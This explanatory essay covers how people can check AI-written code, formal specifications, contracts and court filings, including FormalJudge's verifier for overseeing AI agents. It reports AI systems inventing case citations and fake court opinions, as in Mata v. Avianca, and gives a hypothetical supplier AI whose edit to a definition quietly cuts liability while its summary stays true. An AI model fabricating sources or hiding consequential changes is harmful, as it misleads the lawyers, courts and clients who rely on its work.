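An AI system that explains its own code can describe the intended behaviour instead of what the code does. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *What It Wants Me To Say* by using fixed rules to generate the explanation from the code. In their add-in for Excel, the user types a request, OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code, and the add-in runs the code without showing it to the user. A separate program analyses the code and lists its operations as numbered steps in plain language. The user can edit these steps and submit them as a new request.

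In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for the average length of each one's missions. The code divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the prefix for Space Shuttle missions, appears in the list of missions. Joseph Acaba had spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so the code would give him 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5. That number looks plausible. Astronauts with no Shuttle missions get an empty cell, which makes the journalist suspicious. She then finds the cause in the second step:

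> column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions

She changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, which gives the right number of missions.

For the shop's faulty query, a tool like this might list "select column amount" and "calculate average". The steps wouldn't mention customers, because the query doesn't use them and the tool follows fixed rules. A language model writing a summary might add customers to match the request.

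Liu and colleagues tested the add-in on 24 people. Half saw the steps, and the other half saw a form that prompted them to write better requests. Everyone solved all three tasks, with no significant difference in time or in the number of requests, but the steps changed how people recovered from mistakes. When one task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, the model sometimes counted the games played there. One participant saw "Host City" in the steps and knew immediately what had gone wrong. People who saw the steps were also better at recognising a partly correct answer. In their group, 19 requests moved on to the next part of a task, compared with 7 in the other group.

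Participants said the steps made them trust the results more. The study didn't measure whether they accepted fewer wrong results, so some of that trust may have been overreliance. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, and a mistake would be harder to spot among thousands.

Even fixed rules involve compromises between exact and readable wording. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, which confuses people who don't program, so the add-in adds 1 to each position before showing it and subtracts 1 when the user resubmits the steps. To test the wording, the researchers gave the steps back to Codex as a new request. The new code produced the same output as the original about 85% of the time. In the other cases Codex may have misread accurate steps, so the figure doesn't measure how often the steps were wrong. Still, someone who approves the steps can't assume that new code written from them will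 do the same thing.

### Turning policies into rules

A company that wants software to enforce a policy has to express it as rules that the software can check. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, designed a notation in which experts with little programming experience are meant to write such rules. One of their examples comes from Singapore's railway regulations, which forbid people to chew gum, or try to, anywhere on railway premises:

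```
InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)
```

The arrow means "if … then" and the sign ¬ means "not", so the rule means that if a person *x* is on the railway, *x* must not chew gum. Each name comes with a description in ordinary English. Given a situation, a language model labels each description true, false or unknown for each person, and ordinary software then applies the logic. In one story, Alex chews gum on a train and the gum flies out onto a stranger's shirt. Both people are on the railway, but the story leaves out whether the stranger was chewing, so the software can report a violation only for Alex.

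The symbols have exact meanings, but most of the policy is in the descriptions. `ChewGum(x)` covers anyone who "consumes or attempts to consume" gum. If somebody deleted "or attempts to consume", the formula would look the same, but a passenger caught unwrapping a piece would no longer break the rule. A compliance officer should therefore read the descriptions, which are the part they can read best, at least as carefully as the formula.

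Using these rules alongside a language model's judgement raised the share of detected violations by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether compliance officers or other experts can write the rules correctly or find mistakes in them.

In *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for overseeing AI agents, a language model also writes the rules. It breaks a person's request into separate constraints and extracts the relevant facts from a record of what the agent did. The program verifier Dafny then checks whether the facts satisfy the constraints. Dafny doesn't use the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't directly influence this last step.

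In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the traveller flies, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the system rejects the booking.

The date constraint doesn't quite match the request, though. The request was for check-in on the day of arrival, but the constraint only requires check-in to be no earlier than that day. It would have allowed the agent to book the hotel from 18 March, leaving the traveller with nowhere to sleep for two nights. Dafny can't detect this mismatch because it is an intent gap.

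On a benchmark of agent safety, *FormalJudge* gave the right verdict 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.5, the language model it uses, got 53% to 72% right when it judged the agents directly. However, a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5. No experts confirmed the constraints. Zhou and colleagues found that the remaining errors came mainly from breaking down requests and extracting facts, the two jobs that the language model still does. A person who knew what the request meant could catch many errors in the constraints, but only if they could understand the constraints.

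### Deriving specifications from intentions

Programmers can face the same problem, since many don't read formal specifications fluently. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a system that turns an English description of a program into a formal specification. The system first writes an outline of named parts, each described in English, and then formalises them one at a time. Lee and Heo argue that users can easily check the result against what they intended. Short, named parts probably help, but the evaluation was automatic and involved no users.

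In one of their examples, a grid contains some walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must decide whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. The outline of the specification has two rules:

- If the answer is yes, the position must be inside the grid, and a bomb there must hit every wall.
- If the answer is no, there must be no position in the grid from which a bomb would hit every wall.

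The programmer also supplies an example in which the grid is a single square containing a wall, and the bomb goes in row 1, column 1. If the language model numbered rows from 0, as programming languages often do, the grid's only row would be row 0, and the specification would reject the programmer's correct answer. *Expecto* can detect this conflict before it has defined "hit every wall", because the position is invalid under any definition.

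On 127 problems from programming competitions, three examples per problem raised the number of good specifications from 40 to 59. Lee and Heo counted a specification as good if it accepted all the correct answers in the tests and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. Another 51 specifications accepted all the correct answers but were too loose to reject that many wrong ones. On 501 pieces of real Java code with known bugs, only 42 specifications accepted all the correct behaviour and caught the bug, while 401 accepted all the correct behaviour but missed the bug. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

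A specification that is too loose is hard to detect because people normally give examples of right answers, which it accepts. For a problem about whether two squares overlap, a competing tool produced a specification requiring only that the output be "YES" or "NO". A program that always answered "YES" would satisfy it. A summary such as "The program answers YES or NO depending on whether the squares overlap" would sound right to a programmer, but it would describe the original problem, not the specification.

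### Restating a formula without seeing the request

*Back-translation* turns a formal text back into prose so that a person can compare it with what they wanted. A model that has seen the original request may simply repeat it, as the summary about the squares does. The tool claimcheck is meant to prevent this by hiding the request from the model. In her announcement, *New open tool*, fernanda credits her colleague Nada with building it for a hackathon.

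The tool works on *lemmas*, small theorems that Dafny can prove about a program. Socket's *claimcheck*, the tool's page in a software directory, describes the default procedure. One language model restates each lemma in English without seeing the requirement the lemma is supposed to express. A second model compares the restatement with the requirement and marks the pair "confirmed" or "disputed".

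The developers tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas. They had made eight of the lemmas wrong on purpose, for example by weakening the conclusion or making the lemma true of everything.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, with the first not seeing the requirement | 104 of 108 (96.3%), over three runs |
| One model, told to restate the lemma before comparing | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
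| Claude Code, given everything at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |
| Confirming every pair without reading it | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |

The last row follows from the developers' numbers but isn't in their table. Claude Code did worse than a reviewer who approves everything. The two-model method did much better, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how many bad lemmas it caught. The three runs included 24 judgements of bad lemmas, so the detection rate was between 83% (if all four mistakes were among them) and 100% (if none were).

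The developers attribute the improvement to hiding the requirement. That is plausible, but the methods also used different models and covered different numbers of lemmas per call, and two methods were run only once. People also made the bad lemmas deliberately, and in Mahmud's Verilog tests, artificial faults were easier to spot than an AI's own mistakes.

A later version, also listed by Socket, can report a "gap" when a program's plain-language claim has no corresponding formal statement. A tool that only translates existing formulas would not detect such gaps.

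Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024) add another check before the translation. Their method revises a program, its specification and a test until all three are consistent, then translates the specification into prose for the programmer to inspect. This consistency makes some mistakes less likely, but all three can still be wrong if they rest on the same misunderstanding.

### How back-translation goes wrong

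Misunderstandings can get past claimcheck in the same way. Suppose the first model correctly restates the shop's faulty query as "the average value of all orders". The second model then compares this with the request, "average order value per customer". If it interprets that ambiguous request as the query's author did, it will confirm the match. Only the analyst knows which average she meant, so showing her the restatement is safer than letting another model approve it.

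Names can also give the request away. One lemma in claimcheck's documentation is meant to express the requirement that a counter is never negative:

```dafny
lemma CounterNonNegative(m: int)
  requires Inv(m)
  ensures m >= 0
{}
```

Unless the software removes the name, the first model can infer the requirement from it. Using a neutral name such as `Lemma1` would better test whether the formula itself has the right meaning.

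The same lemma shows how a restatement can leave out a condition. The `requires` line limits the lemma to values that satisfy `Inv`, a condition defined elsewhere in the program. An accurate restatement would be "If *m* satisfies `Inv`, then *m* is at least 0." The simpler version, "The counter is never negative," matches the requirement perfectly but is true only if the counter always satisfies `Inv`. If the program could break that condition, the counter might go below zero even though the lemma was proved.

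Prose can also be vaguer than the formula. "The hotel dates must fit the flight" could describe either the request for the Paris trip or the looser constraint. "Check-in must not be before arrival" describes the constraint accurately, and a careful traveller would see that it allows a late check-in. But even when the prose is accurate, readers still have to work out the consequences themselves, and in the experiment on robot rules, people did no better with a literal English version than with the formula.

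### Showing meaning through examples

Concrete cases do some of that work for the reader. For a flight that arrives on 16 March, the request and the constraint give these results:

| Hotel starts on | Under the request | Under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 16 March | Allowed | Allowed |
| 18 March | Not allowed | Allowed |

If a traveller saw that the system would allow a hotel from 18 March, they would object at once, without reading any logic. The other two bookings would only reassure them, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

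As with the temporal-logic formulas for the red light, software can search for cases where two versions of a rule give different results. If a second model formalised the traveller's request and required the two dates to be equal, the two versions would disagree on any later check-in. The same method works for the shop's two queries. The smallest table on which they differ has three orders. For example, if one customer places two orders of 10 and another places one of 50, the queries return about 23.33 and 30.

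Examples cover only the cases they show. The three bookings above don't show whether the rule about dates applies if the traveller goes by train, but the constraint's "if flying" makes clear that it doesn't. A precise sentence covers every case but leaves the reader to imagine them, so it makes sense to show both the sentence and an example. The traveller might see "The hotel can start on the day of arrival or any later day", followed by the booking for 18 March. Even someone who skimmed the sentence would probably notice the problem in the example.

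Experts can also supply cases the rule should reject. *Expecto* accepts examples of wrong answers as well as right ones, although its tests used only right ones. In the squares problem, a programmer could add two squares that are far apart and mark "YES" as the wrong answer. The specification that accepted any "YES" or "NO" would then fail immediately.

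## AI-drafted contracts, statutes and court filings

If the parties to a contract disagree, a court reads the clause they signed and decides what it requires. A lawyer who approves an AI-drafted contract therefore needs to see the clause itself, because that wording, not a summary, will bind the client. Software can run a database query or apply a formal rule, but no program can certify a contract clause, so people do most of the checking.

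### How a changed definition alters liability

Lawyers build contracts from a few standard devices. A *defined term*, usually written with a capital letter, has the meaning the contract gives it wherever it appears. A *cross-reference* brings in another clause by its number. An exception takes some cases out of a general rule, and often appears in a different part of the contract from the rule. When one side proposes a new version, it normally sends *tracked changes*, which mark deleted and added words much as a diff does for code.

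Suppose a business buys website hosting and technical support from one supplier, with a separate order form for each. Their contract contains these terms:

> **Annual Fees** means the amounts payable under this Agreement in the 12 months before a claim.
>
> 9.2 Except as stated in clause 9.3, the Supplier's liability for a claim shall not exceed the Annual Fees.
>
> 9.3 Clause 9.2 does not apply to a breach of clause 7 (Confidentiality).

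The supplier's AI system proposes replacing "this Agreement" in the definition with "the relevant Order Form". The business pays 540,000 a year for hosting and 60,000 for support. Then a mistake by the support team costs the business 500,000.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Fees for this claim | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Most the business can recover | 500,000 | 60,000 |
| "Liability for a claim can't exceed the annual fees, except for breaches of confidentiality" | True | True |

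The summary in the last row is accurate both before and after the edit, yet the edit costs the business 440,000. Someone who reads only the liability clause (clause 9) will also miss the edit, because that clause hasn't changed. The tracked changes show it, but in the definitions, where it looks like tidying up. To see its effect, the lawyer has to follow the defined term to every clause that uses it. A better summary would have given a figure: "If support fails, the most you can recover is 60,000."

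Software can find a defined term that nobody uses or a reference to a clause that doesn't exist. A reference to the wrong clause is harder for it to detect. If somebody inserts a new clause 5 and renumbers the others by hand, the confidentiality clause moves from 7 to 8, but an exception meant to refer to it may still say "clause 7". Clause 7 still exists, so a simple check won't flag the error. Drafters often put the subject in brackets after the number, as in "clause 7 (Confidentiality)", so that a reader can catch this.

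### Traditional and simplified contracts

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, studied why non-lawyers find the traditional style of contracts hard to read. They analysed about 10 million words and found that rare jargon and *center-embedded* clauses were far more common in contracts than in nine other kinds of English. A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, so the reader has to remember how the outer clause began. In experiments with 184 people, these clauses harmed recall more than the other features did.

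The same researchers then tested lawyers, in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023). They used twelve contract extracts, Big Think reports, each in a traditional version and a simplified one. According to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, 105 US lawyers took part in the first experiment. No participant saw both versions of the same extract, as Transblawg's *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023) explains. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives approximate figures for how much people remembered, including those from the earlier study of nonlawyers:

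| | Traditional version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | More than 50% |

Lawyers did better than nonlawyers with both versions, but they remembered only about as much of the traditional text as nonlawyers did of the simplified one. They also understood the simplified extracts better than the traditional ones, so years of practice had evidently not made the traditional style as easy for them. The researchers wrote each pair to have the same meaning, so precision shouldn't explain the difference.

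This counts against the idea that experts find it easiest to read what they are used to. It isn't evidence for summaries, though, because the simplified extracts were still contract wording that parties could sign. The extracts also contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether lawyers would catch more bad clauses in plain English.

A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the extracts. They considered the simplified versions better written, more likely to win a client's agreement and just as enforceable. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Ken Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, objects to the finding on enforceability. He argues that if two clauses mean the same thing and one is enforceable, so is the other, and he compares the question to asking whether the earth is flat. He seems right that the ratings can't show how courts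 would treat plain wording. At most they show that the lawyers didn't think the simplification had damaged the clause.

Adams also considers the traditional extracts too extreme. One used the phrase *inter se* ("among themselves"), which he found in only 21 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while 3,742 contained the word "negligence". The extracts he saw also left out phrases that lawyers dispute, such as "consequential damages".

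The case for keeping old wording is strongest for those phrases. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, told Scientific American that a lawyer who changes language that courts have already interpreted is "rolling the dice" on how the next court will read it. Martínez replied that if the wording were truly bulletproof, nobody might have challenged it in the first place. Even so, a lawyer has good reason to keep a phrase once a court has settled its meaning, though the sentences around it can still be rewritten.

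Rewriting a sentence can change its meaning by accident. Compare two versions of an invented clause:

> The Supplier may suspend the Service if any invoice that the Customer has not disputed under clause 4 remains unpaid 30 days after its date.

> The Supplier may suspend the Service if an invoice is more than 30 days old and the Customer has neither paid it nor disputed it under clause 4.

The second version is much easier to read, but it changes the date on which the supplier can suspend the service. If the invoice is dated 1 March, the first version allows suspension on 31 March and the second not until 1 April. The words "more than" cause the difference, not the simpler sentence structure, and a careful drafter could have avoided it. An AI system that simplifies a whole contract could make dozens of such changes, and the lawyer would have to compare the versions line by line to find them.

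The old style may survive for reasons besides habit. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, reports that people wrote in a more convoluted way when asked to draft an official law than when asked for an unofficial text with equally complex content. He suggests that the style signals authority. An AI system can easily write in this style, so a clause can sound authoritative even if nobody has thought about it.

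### Citations to cases that don't exist

Court filings contain a more specific signal, the case citation. Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions in a fixed form, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The numbers refer to page 1339 of volume 925 of a series of law reports, and the brackets give the court and the year. ChatGPT made up this case, and two New York lawyers relied on it in a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline.

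The brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

A correct-looking citation used to be fair evidence that the writer had found the case, since it was hard to know the volume and page otherwise. Readers could save time by trusting it. An AI system can now supply the volume, page, court and year without any search, so a correct-looking citation no longer shows that anyone found the case. Detailed descriptions of code changes have also stopped being evidence that someone did the work.

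Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

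Most of the filings come from people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers in the database's October version. Entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin credits better AI models for the recent decline and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". But his database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were, or how many false citations judges and opponents missed.

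### What it takes to check a citation

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sets out what would catch each kind of fault:

| Fault in the filing | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a database of how later courts treated each decision |
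| The argument gives away something the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The first check is easy to automate. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published the guide, offers software that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. It would have flagged citations in the *Mata* brief. But the software only confirms that a case exists, and someone still has to read the case to know what the court decided.

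Some lawyers have corrected the form of a filing without correcting its substance. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

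In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup, and the payments totaled $110,204. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers in another case filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

A filing can go unchecked even when several lawyers are on the case. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The local lawyer among them had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for the errors, and the judge fined only the other two.

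Research tools made for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Many search real legal documents before they answer, but a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. The systems it tested are now old, but in April 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk remains with products from trusted companies. The case involved errors in a brief by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw.

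Courts increasingly punish lawyers for how they respond to mistakes in their filings, as well as for the mistakes themselves. In June the federal appeals court for the western states suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Vaquill quotes the court as saying it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

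Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers who cite false authorities still win because they were right on the merits. The judge then has to find real support for the argument, much as a mathematician might have to repair a false proof of a true theorem.

### Reviewing AI-written briefs and bills

As invented cases become rarer, reviewers will mostly face errors that a lookup can't find. Hicks describes a test in which Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, evaluated AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The briefs looked like ordinary legal writing. A dropped argument is especially hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, so the reviewer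 has to remember what should be there.

Harvey's test measured the models, not the lawyers who would review their work. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring that review. Law students completed six legal tasks with a general reasoning model from OpenAI, with a legal research tool, or without AI. Those with the general model produced deeper analysis, but the work they handed in still contained some invented material. Those with the research tool handed in about as much invented material as students working without AI. The participants were students, and the researchers didn't plant errors for them to find, so the trial gives no detection rate for practising lawyers.

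Legislators have also approved AI drafts. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the draft unchanged, and his colleagues passed it unanimously. He didn't reveal that ChatGPT had written it until after it had become law. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its legislation.

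The vote in Porto Alegre shows that the councillors couldn't tell, or didn't ask, whether a person had thought the text through. It isn't evidence that they missed a mistake, since the law was short and may have been sound. A bad clause in a contract binds the parties who signed it, while one in a statute binds everyone the law covers until the legislature amends it or a court intervenes.

### How Catala puts law and code side by side

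Some laws are close to being programs already. US tax law, for example, lets people keep part of the profit from selling their main home tax-free. Section 121 of the tax code begins with the general rule, which requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph limits the tax-free amount to $250,000. Another raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint return, provided that:

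- at least one spouse meets the ownership requirement,
- both meet the residence requirement, and
- neither is ineligible because of another recent sale, under a rule that comes later in the section.

If a couple fails these conditions, their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried. Suppose a couple makes a $400,000 profit on a home that only one of them has lived in long enough. Their limit is $250,000 plus zero, so $150,000 is taxable. The summary "Married couples can keep up to $500,000 tax-free" would wrongly suggest that they owe no tax on the profit.

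Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed a programming language for laws of this kind. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the matching code directly below each paragraph. Here is a simplified illustration in that style:

```
(1) The tax-free gain shall not exceed $250,000.

    definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(2)(A) For certain joint returns, substitute $500,000.

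    exception definition gain_cap
      under condition joint_return
        and either_spouse_meets_ownership
        and both_spouses_meet_residence
        and neither_spouse_ineligible
      consequence equals $500,000
```

The program uses $250,000 unless the condition for the exception holds. Logicians call this *default logic*, and Catala's version also ranks exceptions to settle conflicts between them. Most programming languages encourage people to list the special cases first and the general case last, which is the reverse of how legislators write. Because Catala keeps the legislators' order, a lawyer can compare the law with the code one paragraph at a time, and a programmer can see which lines to revise when the law changes.

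Merigoux and colleagues want a lawyer and a programmer to work through the statute together, with the programmer writing the code and the lawyer reviewing it. Lawyers helped choose the programming language's keywords and preferred wordy ones to the compact symbols programmers like. Four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121, because the team considered every situation that could arise.

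In French government agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed prose specification and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. Programmers and lawyers at one agency told researchers that the prose was often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking what it meant. These interviews offer some direct support for working from the legal text instead of an explanation of it, though they were not a controlled comparison.

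There is less evidence that lawyers can check Catala code. Merigoux and colleagues showed code for part of Section 121 to 18 French law students with no programming experience. After a presentation and a briefing on the law, the students had 10 minutes to read the code and later 15 minutes to question the researchers. The researchers had planted one error by changing a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to", which can turn a maximum into a minimum.

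The last question asked whether the students could certify that the code did exactly what the law required and, if not, whether it contained mistakes. Seven answered yes after the discussion, and two of them spotted the error, a reversed comparison. The researchers call this very encouraging, and it is respectable for people who had first seen program code that day. The other five missed the error, but it isn't clear that they all meant to approve the code, because a yes could have answered either part of the question. Nobody tested experienced tax lawyers, or compared this layout with code alone or a prose explanation.

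### When two programs encode the same law

The researchers got stronger evidence from writing the whole calculation of French family benefits in Catala, using 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. They compared its answers with those of the French government's online simulator and found no differences.

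The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the team looked at the source code behind it, 365 lines of Python from a project called OpenFisca, and found an error. The benefits normally have an income cap, but the law removes it for families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's programmers had missed this exception, and they fixed the code when the researchers told them.

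Testing had not revealed the mistake, presumably because no test household was a one-child family overseas with an income above the cap. Software could have searched for a household for which the two programs gave different results, as it can for two versions of a database query. Someone would then have had to read the law to decide which program was right. Writing the law in code a second time helped because it produced an independent version to compare and required the researchers to work through every article.

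Programmers working independently can disagree even about a simple law. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and recorded speeds for a car's hour-long drive. Each programmer wrote a program to issue speeding tickets, and the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

The programmers had exact data, but a speed limit doesn't specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten minutes. With one reading a second, that could be one ticket or 600. It also doesn't specify whether to ignore a single reading just over the limit, as a police officer probably would. A lawyer who read only one of these programs might find it reasonable and never realise the programmer had made a choice. Programs agreed more closely within a subgroup that worked from a detailed written specification,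 but whoever wrote it had already made the choices for them.

*CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs, acknowledges that turning law into code is a form of legal interpretation and can go wrong even when lawyers and programmers do it together. An AI system that translates law into code also has to interpret it. Lawyers reviewing the code need to know where the law left a choice open, and they may not be able to tell from the statute or the finished program.

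### Open-ended terms and calculation rules

Many legal terms are vague on purpose, because the parties can't list every situation in advance and so leave some of the judgement to a court. A supplier might promise to make "reasonable efforts" to restore a service after a failure. To put that in code, somebody would have to replace it with a term like "within four hours". A supplier who took five hours during a flood would then be in breach, while one who could have fixed the fault in ten minutes could wait nearly four hours.

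Vague wording can cause disputes, and Adams includes promises of "efforts" among the phrases that regularly do. But a client may prefer an occasional dispute to a fixed rule that produces the wrong result. An AI system that replaced "reasonable" with a number to make a contract easier to check would change what the parties had agreed to.

Merigoux and colleagues largely accept this objection. They designed Catala for what they call computational law, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the law defines its categories and doesn't normally expect officials to use judgement. They also cite a 1956 article by Layman Allen, an early advocate of using logic in legal drafting, who thought courts should keep some role in filling gaps. The objection is much weaker for calculation rules. A government that pays benefits to millions of people needs a program anyway, and it is better if lawyers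 can read that program beside the law.

Even calculation rules need some interpretation. Section 121 requires two years of residence, but Catala counts durations in days, so someone has to decide how many days make two years. The total could be 730, or 731 if one is a leap year. US tax regulations set the number at 730, and a programmer who didn't know that could easily write a program that refused the tax break to someone who qualified.

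The harder term in Section 121 is "principal residence", since people with two homes may disagree with the tax authority about which is the main one. The Catala program takes as input the periods when each person used the property as a principal residence. This is a sensible way to combine code with open-ended terms, because software does the arithmetic and a person still makes the judgement. But the judgement may now fall to a taxpayer filling in a form, and if they choose the wrong home, the program will calculate the wrong tax even if its code has no errors.
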